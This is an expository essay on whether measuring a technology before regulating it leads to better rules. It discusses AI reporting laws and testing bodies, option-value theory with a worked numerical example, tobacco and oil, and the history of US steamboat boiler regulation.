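# Does building measurement capacity first lead to effective technology regulation?

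## What measuring first means and how its effects can be judged

Governments often study a technology for years before they put legal limits on it. They fund research, set up monitoring stations, write test methods or require companies to hand over data. Some limits follow quickly, some take decades, and some never come. Whether the early study helps produce a good limit or mostly postpones one is an old question in environmental and safety policy. It now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where governments have set up testing bodies and passed reporting laws while still arguing about limits.

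Measurement capacity means the instruments, methods, staff, data and legal access that let a government find out what a technology does. A ministry with an excellent laboratory but no right to enter the factory has only part of it. A binding rule is a legal limit or duty on conduct that carries a penalty, such as a cap on the sulphur in fuel. A reporting duty is a legal requirement to disclose data, tests or incidents, without limiting the conduct reported. Regulators can also fine a firm for failing to report, so the two differ in what they restrict more than in how strict they are. A measurement-first strategy means building measurement capacity before setting binding rules, in the expectation that the rules will then be better or easier to adopt.

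Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and "process" regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Their process category goes beyond reporting duties to include whistleblower protection and labels on AI-generated content. They think limited evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule and a reason to adopt process rules at once, and they warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay action.

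### Four kinds of measurement programme

People use "measuring first" for at least four very different activities. Research into causes investigates how a harm arises, for instance whether cigarette smoke produces lung cancer. Monitoring tracks conditions over time, as a network of air-quality stations does. Test methods score products in a repeatable way, as crash tests do for cars. Reporting duties require firms to disclose facts that only they hold. California, New York and Illinois have passed such reporting laws for advanced AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

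Each kind of measurement leaves a government with a different amount of work to do before it has a workable rule. Research can establish that a limit is needed without giving inspectors a way to tell who exceeds it. A monitoring network can record worsening air without identifying the polluter. A product test comes closest to a workable rule, because the regulator can write the limit in the units of the test and enforce it with the same equipment. Reports from firms may arrive quickly and in detail, but the firm has chosen how to measure and may have reasons not to look hard for problems. Success with one kind of measurement is therefore weak evidence for another, and much loose argument about measuring first comes from treating them as the same.

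### The 2021 proposal for AI

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) sets out an early and detailed version of the strategy for AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They complained that companies released AI systems faster than governments could learn about them, and that officials relied on convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as measuring repeatedly to reveal changes.

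Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor two things. One was the AI systems already in use. Governments would check how reliable these systems are in unfamiliar settings, whether they treat groups of people differently, and whether someone could use them to cause harm. The two took face recognition as their model. In 2018 an academic audit called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, published tests of more than a hundred face-recognition systems that found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark thought such audits should run continuously.

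The other suggestion was to monitor research for early signs of what companies would release next. Officials could count publications by field, follow scores on benchmarks (standard tests researchers use to compare systems), and estimate the data, money and computing power behind new results. For example, a government could compare progress on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, with progress on deliberately harder versions of it, to see whether reliability was improving as fast as scores on the standard test. It could also track who was using very large amounts of computing power, since the amount used to train a language model is related to what the model can do.

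Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the objectives and keep control of the core datasets and tools, while universities and contractors did part of the work. Work done in-house would fit policy needs better and leave the state with skilled staff and less dependence on others. In a footnote, they imagined governments testing what is commercially available, with no more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer could expect. Their programme therefore consists mostly of monitoring and product testing, with almost no compulsory reporting by firms.

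Proponents of measuring first listed six uses for it: checking whether systems comply with regulation, ranking products so that firms compete to improve, putting impact assessments on a firmer footing, comparing countries, directing research money and giving early warning. They expected better information to speed up regulation, and also to let governments intervene earlier by means lighter than regulation. A successful programme would end in a rule under the first expectation, but under the second it might end without one because a published ranking had already changed what firms do.

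They also predicted that if governments did nothing, firms would exploit the gap to release harmful systems, surprised policymakers would resort to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking", and private interests would pay for measurement schemes that suited them. They acknowledged that their own idea could fail if the measurement body had no connection to the parts of government that make decisions. To prevent this, they proposed beginning with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy need and to identified users. The paper doesn't test its main claim against history. It relies on the usefulness of inflation figures and traffic counts, and leaves case studies to later work.

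Anthropic and the Ada Lovelace Institute both took up the idea in 2023. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) described the ability to measure AI systems as "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation" and asked Congress to raise NIST's AI funding by 15 million dollars over the 2023 level. The Anthropic memo behind the request cites the 2021 paper. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) recommended immediate pilot projects, which could include a public repository of AI harms, monitoring of computing use, and a request that leading laboratories tell the government when they begin large training runs. "Prerequisite" is a much stronger word than "enabler". It implies that no government has ever regulated a technology effectively without measurement, a claim that can be checked against history. If measurement merely helps, the question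 is how much and when.

Much of the present argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples in March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing such a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release. Evaluators need access that no customer has. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days with certain models before the first outside partners receive them (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The order concerns hacking ability, and participation is voluntary. NIST now also houses the US government's AI testing body, the Center for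 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### What would count as success

A measurement programme can affect regulation in three ways. It can change when a government adopts a binding rule, or whether it adopts one at all. It can lead the government to base the form of the rule on what the programme measured. It can also change how much harm people suffer once the rule is in force. These effects are worth judging separately, because a government may legislate quickly and achieve nothing, or take thirty years over a rule that then works very well.

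Influence on form is the easiest of the three to detect but the hardest to evaluate. If officials have measured one substance for a decade and the law then limits that substance, the link is clear. But they may have chosen that substance because it was easy to measure. Such a measure can serve as a proxy for what matters, as when the computing power used to train an AI model is used to estimate the model's dangers. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power may be the only workable threshold until agencies can evaluate risks well. They also argue that research neglects harms that are hard to study in a laboratory. Rules based on that research will tend to neglect the same harms.

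"Never" also needs careful interpretation. If the measurements showed little danger, leaving the technology alone was the right decision, and the programme saved everyone from a needless rule. That differs from a programme that found danger but led to no action, or one that continued only because nobody had to decide. These cases are easier to tell apart if the programme had a trigger, meaning a result, deadline or event, fixed in advance, that obliged the government to decide whether to make a rule. A historian can then usually find the decision and the reasons for it. If there was no trigger, the lack of a recorded decision could mean either that the findings were reassuring or that the government neglected the problem.

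### Why the effects are hard to see

Measuring a programme's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe. The UK Government's *Magenta Book*, its guidance on evaluating public policy, lists the usual rival explanations for an outcome: broader trends, coincidence, other interventions and selection bias. Comparing the situation before and after a programme does little to rule these out. The UK Government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* gives such comparisons the lowest level of confidence, except in the rare cases where no other explanation is plausible.

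A comparison with a group without the policy works better. For this to be feasible, the *Magenta Book* says, the intervention should be discrete, its effect should be large and quick, and a comparable group should exist. A national measurement programme meets almost none of these conditions. It starts everywhere at once, there is only one per country, and any effect on the law depends on ministers, courts and elections and takes many years. The effect of inspecting some factories more closely than others is far easier to study, so the most rigorous evidence tends to be about narrower questions.

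Disasters make the effects of measuring first even harder to judge. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) points to a large literature on crises that spur new regulation, and *Policy Shock*, the book in which it appears, describes responses that range from cosmetic gestures to tighter standards. Suppose a government inspects dams for ten years, a dam bursts, and the legislature passes a dam safety law within months. The inspections may have been irrelevant. The flood may explain why the law passed that year, with the inspection records shaping its contents. Or the inspections may have delayed the law by reassuring everyone. The order of events is the same in all three cases, so only the details of the law and the debate over it can distinguish them.

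The reasons a government set up a measurement programme can also bias estimates of its effects. *Unnatural Experiments?*, Besley and Case's study of workers' compensation in the American states, starts from the premise that policies respond to economic and political conditions, so anyone estimating their effects may first have to account for those conditions. Governments likewise measure what already worries them. A worried public might well have obtained a rule without the measurement, in which case crediting the measurement overstates its effect. The bias can also run the other way. Where a powerful industry opposes any limit, a study may be the most that ministers can get through, and measurement then appears to cause a delay that was really due to the opposition.

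The last difficulty is that famous cases are not a fair sample. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how this can mislead. Scholars of economic development had concentrated on a few fast-growing countries, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five tightly controlled organised labour, and many of the scholars concluded that controlling labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and plotted the scores against growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression statistically accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among the East Asian countries alone, but for 7 per cent in the wider set, where more repression was associated with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, but few scholars had studied them.

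Histories of regulation can mislead about whether measuring first works when cases are chosen by their outcome. A writer who starts with a celebrated law and works backwards will generally find a laboratory, but will learn nothing about the laboratories whose work led to no law. A critic who starts with tobacco will find decades of study and delay. The literature on AI is open to this problem. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. That selection suits his purpose of examining those proposals, but it cannot show how often any approach works. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) observed that researchers had largely picked their cases for advanced AI by intuition.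 They instead searched systematically across US federal agencies, scoring them on measures such as the number of restrictions they impose and the share of staff with doctorates. This is a real improvement, but the agencies they recommend all regulate something, so the search is unlikely to find a technology that officials studied and then chose not to regulate.

Some political scientists think the warning against choosing cases by their outcome is now applied too strictly. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* calls for reconsidering it, at least for research that aims to build theories. That seems right for learning how a measurement led to a law. A single well-documented success can show how, but it cannot show how often this happens.

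### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show when it is worth waiting to measure, but not how common those conditions are. Case histories can trace how a finding reached lawmakers or failed to reach them. Paired comparisons can show whether two similar problems turned out differently when measurement differed, though the two will always differ in other ways too. Counts of whole programmes, including forgotten ones, can show how often measurement is followed by a rule. Natural experiments compare places or times with and without a change that researchers did not control, and can show how monitoring affects behaviour. Randomised trials come closest to showing what would have happened otherwise, but they usually test one form of monitoring in one place under existing rules. The record of AI testing bodies and reporting laws can show what governments have done with measurements of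 AI, but it is still too short to reveal much about harm.

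## Theory: when waiting to measure pays and when it costs

The economic case for waiting comes from two papers about land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) examines the choice between preserving land and developing it permanently. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considers a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. In both papers, the value of the undeveloped land is uncertain, but people will know more about it later. Henry proves that a planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

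### Option value

Such a planner overlooks option value, the gain from keeping a decision open until more information arrives. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a two-period model. An owner who leaves the land alone in the first period can still choose in the second whether to clear it. Let P be the second-period benefit of preserving the land and C the benefit of clearing it. If the owner will know both before choosing, they can take the larger, so their expected benefit today is E[max(P, C)]. If they commit to a plan today, they can only choose the option with the higher average benefit, which gives max(E[P], E[C]). The first value is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the option value.

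*Quasi-option value*, a chapter by the OECD, gives a numerical example. An owner waits one period and learns whether a forest is very valuable. If it is, preserving it brings a total of 320 and clearing it brings 140. If it is not, preserving it brings 60 and clearing it still brings 140. The owner who waited preserves the forest in the first case and clears it in the second. An owner who cleared it at the start no longer has that choice.

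Fisher points out that waiting has this value only if the owner learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. A government gains nothing by postponing a rule if it funds no studies, or if it funds excellent studies but can no longer act on the results.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add two qualifications. First, information usually costs money, sometimes more than it is worth. Second, it matters whether anyone can learn without development. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest stands, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. If development is the only way to learn, the case for some development is stronger. Both situations occur with new technologies. A laboratory can crash-test a car before anyone buys it, but the effect of smartphones on teenagers became visible only after teenagers had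 them.

Few studies estimate the size of option value. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified extra conservation but mattered less than ordinary valuation questions, such as whether to count benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, people wanted more than three-quarters of what they would pay for the clean-up as compensation for giving up a year of learning.

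In the land example, only clearing the forest is irreversible, so option value is a reason to leave it standing. With a risky technology, both regulating and waiting can be irreversible. A rule may force firms to spend money they can never recover, while the absence of a rule may allow damage that nobody can repair. The OECD makes this point about global warming, where postponing controls saves money that might prove wasted but also lets the warming continue. Option value is therefore a reason to choose whichever course leaves more choices open, which is sometimes an early rule.

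### Collingridge's dilemma

The land models assume that the owner will be as free to act later as now. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that this assumption is often untrue of technology. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. A technology's effects appear only after firms have built it into products and people have adjusted their lives to it, and by then many of them have reasons to resist restrictions.

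Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's proposed response to it. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, and he called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Mistakes are slow and expensive to correct in projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure, among which he included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Someone who cannot predict a technology's harms may still be able to estimate how hard it would be to change course.

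Regulation since 1980 has worked better than the dilemma suggests. Parson's UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies managed many risks well. A new machine often does harm in a familiar way, such as by burning fuel, so regulators can predict much of the harm. Rules still tend to arrive late. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before cleaning them up. Parson counts such late regulation as a success only where nature suffers no sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime.

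The hardest cases in Parson's review involve newly discovered causes of harm, such as chemicals that people had thought harmless but that were destroying the ozone layer. In other cases, a government or profession can restrict a technology first and measure its risks during the restriction. When biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, some feared that an altered organism might escape and spread. Scientists paused the research while experts assessed the danger, then resumed it under tighter laboratory rules. Public agencies funded much of the research, which made the pause easier to enforce than a pause in sales of a popular product would be.

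### A worked example

In this invented example, a technology has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it does 100 units of harm a year. A rule costs 20 units a year and stops all the harm. The government looks five years ahead and gives every year equal weight. For now, the example assumes that one year of measuring is free and reveals whether the technology is dangerous.

| Strategy | Cost if dangerous | Cost if safe | Expected cost |
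|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 5 × 20 = 100 | 5 × 20 = 100 | 100 |
| No rule | 5 × 100 = 500 | 0 | 0.3 × 500 = 150 |
| Measure for one year, then decide | 100 + (4 × 20) = 180 | 0 | 0.3 × 180 = 54 |
| Rule now, repealed after one year if safe | 5 × 20 = 100 | 20 | (0.3 × 100) + (0.7 × 20) = 44 |

If the only choice is between a permanent rule and no rule, the government should adopt the rule, since 100 is less than 150. Measuring for a year first is much better than either. Compared with the permanent rule, it saves 100 units if the technology is safe and costs an extra 80 if it is dangerous, for an expected gain of 46, which is the option value as the OECD defines it. The government should therefore not pay more than 46 for the study.

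The temporary rule does better still. It differs from measuring first only in the first year, when leaving the technology unregulated causes 30 units of harm on average (0.3 × 100) and regulating it costs 20. If the probability of danger were below 0.2, the expected harm in that year would be less than the cost of the rule, and measuring first would do better. People who disagree about whether to wait may disagree only about this probability.

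Measurement often takes longer than a year. If it takes D years, a dangerous technology does 100D units of harm before the government acts, and the rule then costs 20 in each of the remaining 5 − D years. The expected cost is 0.3 × [100D + 20(5 − D)], which simplifies to 30 + 24D. It reaches 100, the cost of a permanent rule adopted at the start, when D is about 2.9, so a three-year study leaves people slightly worse off than that rule would.

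A government may also fail to act on what it learns. Suppose that measuring takes one year and that the government then regulates a dangerous technology with probability q. The danger costs 100 in the first year. Over the next four years, it costs 80 with a rule and 400 without one. The expected cost is 0.3 × [100 + 80q + 400(1 − q)], or 150 − 96q. This equals the original 54 when q = 1, and the expected cost exceeds 100 when q is below about 0.52.

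This probability depends on both the quality of the measurement and politics. If a test detects four in five dangerous technologies and the legislature acts on three in five of those findings, q is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the permanent rule would have been slightly better. A longer study is justified only if the government is more likely to act on its findings. With both delays included, the cost is 150 − 24q(5 − D), so a two-year study has to lead to a rule about 69 per cent of the time to be worth doing.

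### Harm that grows or lasts

So far the harm has stayed at 100 a year and stopped as soon as the rule took effect. Suppose instead that it grows as the technology spreads, from 100 in the first year to 200 in the second and 500 in the fifth. A one-year study followed by the right decision still costs 54, because the rule arrives before the growth begins. But the study leaves much less room for delay or failure to act. It becomes worse than a permanent rule if it takes longer than about 1.9 years. If it takes one year, the expected cost is 450 − 396q, and the government has to act on bad findings at least 88 per cent of the time for the study to be worthwhile.

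Measuring first does worse when harm continues after a rule takes effect. Suppose the harm is still 100 a year, but one unregulated year of a dangerous technology also causes L units of damage in each of the next four years, which no later rule can prevent. A pollutant that stays in the soil would do this. The expected cost of measuring first rises from 54 to 54 + 1.2L, and it passes 100 when L is about 38. This damage would occur even with a quick study and a perfectly responsive government. The expected cost of the temporary rule stays at 44, since it prevents the first year's use.

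In all these versions, the government benefits from finding out whether the technology is safe. Growth and permanence don't reduce that benefit, but they weaken the case for leaving the technology unregulated in the meantime.

### Evidence and delay: tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues base their warning about calls for more evidence on earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries promoted doubtful science and then used the resulting doubt as a reason to wait. They cite S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped the company resist action on smoking but later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

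Bommasani and colleagues recount the history of tobacco regulation in the California report. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a 52 per cent higher death rate. The US Surgeon General confirmed the link to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful, but they had lobbied against stronger warnings and funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. Litigation eventually exposed much of this, and a 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated 200 to 240 billion dollars over the first 25 years.

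Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar case in energy. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might rise by a quarter by 2000, possibly melting ice caps and raising sea levels. Researchers at ExxonMobil later projected warming accurately, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have given policymakers the evidence they needed for a better response.

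In the worked example's terms, these are mainly cases of low q. By 1964 the US government had measured the harm of smoking well enough to act, but it did very little. On climate, the companies' internal findings matched those of independent academics, so outsiders already had the main result. Compulsory disclosure might have made doubt harder to spread, but we cannot tell from these cases how much sooner a strong rule would have followed. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone is insufficient, because the tobacco companies distorted public understanding of evidence that was already available.

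Repeated demands for study also lengthen D. A one-year study looks worthwhile at a cost of 54. If opponents respond to its result by demanding a second study and then a third, the cost rises to 102, even though each extra year seemed modest when proposed.

Casper and colleagues want the first AI rules to be process rules that produce evidence. They list 15 objectives, most of which would require developers to document things such as risk assessments, computing use, security measures or serious incidents. They argue that requiring this matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers commonly warn engineers that a candid email about a design fault may be shown to a jury. If every developer has to keep such records and courts can compare them, a careless company becomes easier to identify and sue.

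Bommasani and colleagues reach a related position, which they summarise as "trust but verify". They propose that developers publish information about their models and safety practices, because developers know the most about them, and that outsiders check the claims. They also propose protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harm after release. They took no position on any particular bill; California passed its reporting law later in 2025. They stopped short of accusing AI companies of having the same motives as tobacco companies.

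The worked example supports much of this. A reporting duty is far less burdensome than a limit on conduct, so it can be worthwhile even when danger is unlikely. It can shorten D and improve the odds of detecting a danger, but its effect on the political part of q is less certain. The proposal by Casper and colleagues partly addresses this, since courts could act on the records even if legislators did not. Critics worry that such duties will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that heavier regulation was needed, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

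The claim that industry controls the evidence needs some qualification. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments to US federal agencies on 40 AI matters. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material through public comments. The study did not test whether companies influence which research gets done or delay rules in other ways.

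The danger was real with both tobacco and oil, but Parson's article describes a case in which study may have shown a suspected danger to be unfounded. Some experts feared that new particle accelerators near New York and Geneva might set off an event that destroyed the Earth. Scientists assessed the risk, the experiments went ahead, and nothing happened. Parson cautions that this good outcome might have been luck, because so little was known about the risk.

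### Losing the power to act

Delay can also leave a government unable to carry out a decision. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this argument about AI, asking whether governments could still restrain its development if they later decided they had to. Barnett considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computing power and keeps large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, and lists 15 developments that could make it unworkable. Barnett classes four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

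The most serious of these concern models that already exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model may take only a few. The model is a file that fits on ordinary storage, and training spreads copies of it across many machines. No known method would let one government prove to another that it had deleted every copy, and a ban on training a dangerous model cannot contain it once it has leaked.

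In the worked example, Barnett's argument implies that q falls as D rises. Suppose a government could impose an effective rule with probability 0.9 after one year of study but only 0.6 after two. Measuring for one year would cost about 64 and measuring for two years about 107. The second year would make measuring first worse than the permanent rule, even if it produced better information.

Nobody knows the real rate of decline. Barnett says there are no clear points of no return, and governments may recognise one only after passing it. The proposed response is to take steps now that preserve the option to act: tracking AI chips, keeping chip manufacture concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and improving diplomacy between the United States and China.

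Barnett describes the costs of these steps as relatively small. That is plausible for reporting, but some of the other steps restrict conduct. Limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, for example, would push them towards renting computing power from large companies. The paper therefore goes beyond a measurement-first strategy. Collecting reports would alert a government to a dangerous model but would not give it the power to recover the copies.

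### The case for waiting

Many supporters of waiting accept that AI may be dangerous but doubt that governments know enough to write good rules. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on advanced AI, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that new regulation should wait until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

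An early rule may aim at the wrong target. Parson counts AI among technologies whose single name covers many different activities, and warns that rules for such technologies can cover too much, miss the real danger or be easy to avoid. Researchers got around clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell research, for example. To show the urgency of acting, Barnett gives estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls, ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At those rates, though, a legal threshold on computing power that captures a dangerous ability this year could miss it next year.

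This objection matters in the worked example. Suppose the temporary rule stops only a share s of the harm in its first year, after which the government repeals or corrects it. Its expected cost is then 44 + 30(1 − s), so measuring first is better if the rule stops less than two-thirds of the harm. A permanent rule with a bad target is far worse. If it stops none of the harm, it costs 250, which is more than having no rule.

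Supporters of waiting add that governments rarely repeal rules, since officials and firms that have adapted to a rule may defend it. If r is the probability that a rule on a safe technology is removed, the expected cost of regulating first is 100 − 56r, which is below the 54 of ideal measurement only if r is above about 0.82. Making the rule expire unless the legislature renews it would raise r. Bommasani and colleagues cite American pesticide regulation as a milder example of correction, since officials can grant conditional approvals and re-evaluate products as knowledge improves.

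In the example, the rule disappears only when the technology proves safe, but real governments can also repeal rules for reasons unrelated to evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led the Department of Commerce to propose reporting requirements for models and computing power. President Trump revoked the order after taking office in January 2025.

Fisher and Hanemann's point about learning provides another argument for waiting. The temporary rule costs 44 only if the government can find out whether the technology is safe while the rule is in force. If the rule is a ban and the danger appears only in ordinary use, the government can't learn what would justify repeal, and the cost rises to 100. A limited trial might then be better than either a ban or unrestricted sale. This argument is weaker where laboratories can test the product before release, and very weak against a reporting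 duty that allows use to continue.

A fair comparison has to assume that governments are as likely to adopt a needed rule as to repeal a needless one. If they do each half the time, measuring first costs 102 and regulating first costs 72. With these numbers, regulating first costs less whenever the two probabilities are equal. Measuring first costs less if governments are much more likely to adopt a needed rule than to repeal a needless one. For instance, if those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, measuring first costs about 64 and regulating first about 83.

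## Case histories: steamboat boilers, London smoke and leaded petrol

In the worked example, the value of measuring first depended mostly on how long the measuring took and how often the government acted on a bad result. This section gives the actual dates of measurement and government action in three episodes from American and British history. In each, public bodies measured a dangerous technology and a rule that reduced the danger eventually followed, which is partly why people remember these cases.

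### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats reached the Mississippi in 1811, and within twenty years the river towns depended on them for trade and news. On the western rivers they ran on high-pressure boilers, which sometimes burst, usually at or near a dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) traces these explosions to the boilers' water pump, which ran off the main drive shaft and so stopped whenever the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level fell, and the heat weakened the exposed metal.

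Officials had some idea of what to require long before anyone ran an experiment. In 1817 the Philadelphia city council appointed a panel, which could not say why boilers exploded but still recommended two safety valves on each boiler, one of them locked against tampering, and a pressure test like the one gunmakers used on barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The French government acted sooner, imposing technical rules on high-pressure engines from the 1820s. The Academy of Sciences wrote the standards and the state mining administration supervised them, according to Fressoz's *Political economy of safety standards*.

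On 24 February 1830 a boiler on the Helen McGregor burst at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. Congress told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to find out how to prevent such accidents. His investigators got little help, because steamboat owners considered the matter none of the government's business and had no duty to answer. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a customs surveyor in New York who tried repeatedly to visit one steamboat and always found the captain absent or indisposed.

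Ingham had more success with the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, which had begun its own inquiry that year but could afford only questionnaires. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500, and Ingham agreed to pay for them. Historians generally regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

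Bache's group worked from 1831 to 1836. They built a small glass boiler so they could watch the water inside, and a three-foot iron boiler set in a brick furnace. They also blew up other boilers in an abandoned quarry outside the city. A separate group under Walter Johnson built machines to measure how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper.

The experiments disproved several popular theories. Bache's group showed that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, which ruled out the theory that this hydrogen then exploded. When the group raised the pressure slowly, the boiler still burst, contrary to Western steamboat men's belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst one. Injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further, although another theory held that the water would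 flash into high-pressure vapour.

The group also tested the soft alloy plugs that French law required, which were meant to melt and release steam if a boiler overheated. Steam pressure forced some of the metals out of the alloy, which made the plugs unreliable. Bache suggested enclosing the alloy in a tube.

The Institute sent the House of Representatives its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. It recommended inspection and certification, minimum standards for safety devices, operating procedures and crews, and penalties for anyone who did not meet them. The scientists also supplied a draft bill, but Brockmann writes in *Exploding Steamboats Senate Debates and Technical Reports* that a key part of it was crossed out.

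Congress showed little interest. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838 at President Van Buren's urging, but the House would not pass it. On 25 April, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati. Estimates of the dead range from 81 to more than 150. The House then relented and passed the bill, which became law on 7 July.

The law adopted very little of what the Institute had recommended. In *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers, the U.S. Congress required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. The owner paid the inspector five dollars for his opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but Congress specified no test and no limit on pressure. It also ordered crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. Bache, whose research the government had paid for, had warned in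 1831 that doing so could cause an explosion, because the escaping steam would make the water foam up against overheated metal.

By March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce had found inspectors who issued certificates without going aboard. The committee considered water pressure the only practical test of a boiler's strength. In this test, an inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps it above working pressure. A weak boiler leaks or splits, but less violently than in a steam explosion. Inspectors rarely if ever did this, because the law did not require it. The committee also agreed with Bache about the safety valve, although it credited the Act with improving safety "in some degree".

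Congress responded with more study. In 1843 *An Act to modify the act* of 1838 ordered a board of three examiners to report on whether water pressure was the best test and what pressure limit the law should set. The examiners had a deadline, but Congress did not have to decide anything after receiving their report. A bill in the Congress of 1843 to 1845 would have required the water-pressure test, but no law did so until 1852. In December 1848 the Commissioner of Patents produced another report on boiler explosions, which reprinted long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work.

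The second Act came on 30 August 1852, after another run of disasters. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven boiler explosions in the preceding eight months. That seems high, since the rates and traffic estimates in Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, though accidents on eastern waters would add to that total.

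This time the U.S. Congress set exact requirements. Inspectors had to test the boilers of passenger steamers every year, using water at one and a half times the working pressure for high-pressure boilers. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron, could run at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors had to rate other high-pressure boilers against that standard. Boats needed gauges, fusible alloys and a way to supply water to the boilers even when the boat was standing still. The government took over paying the inspectors, who also gained the power to license engineers and pilots.

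#### Did the Acts reduce explosions?

Langlois and colleagues estimated the number of explosions per million person-miles (one person carried one mile) on the western rivers. The rate rose from 0.080 in 1825 to a peak of 0.101 in 1830, then fell to 0.024 in 1838, 0.0056 in 1851 and 0.0022 in 1860. Boats were therefore becoming much safer per mile long before any effective law, but disasters continued because traffic was growing.

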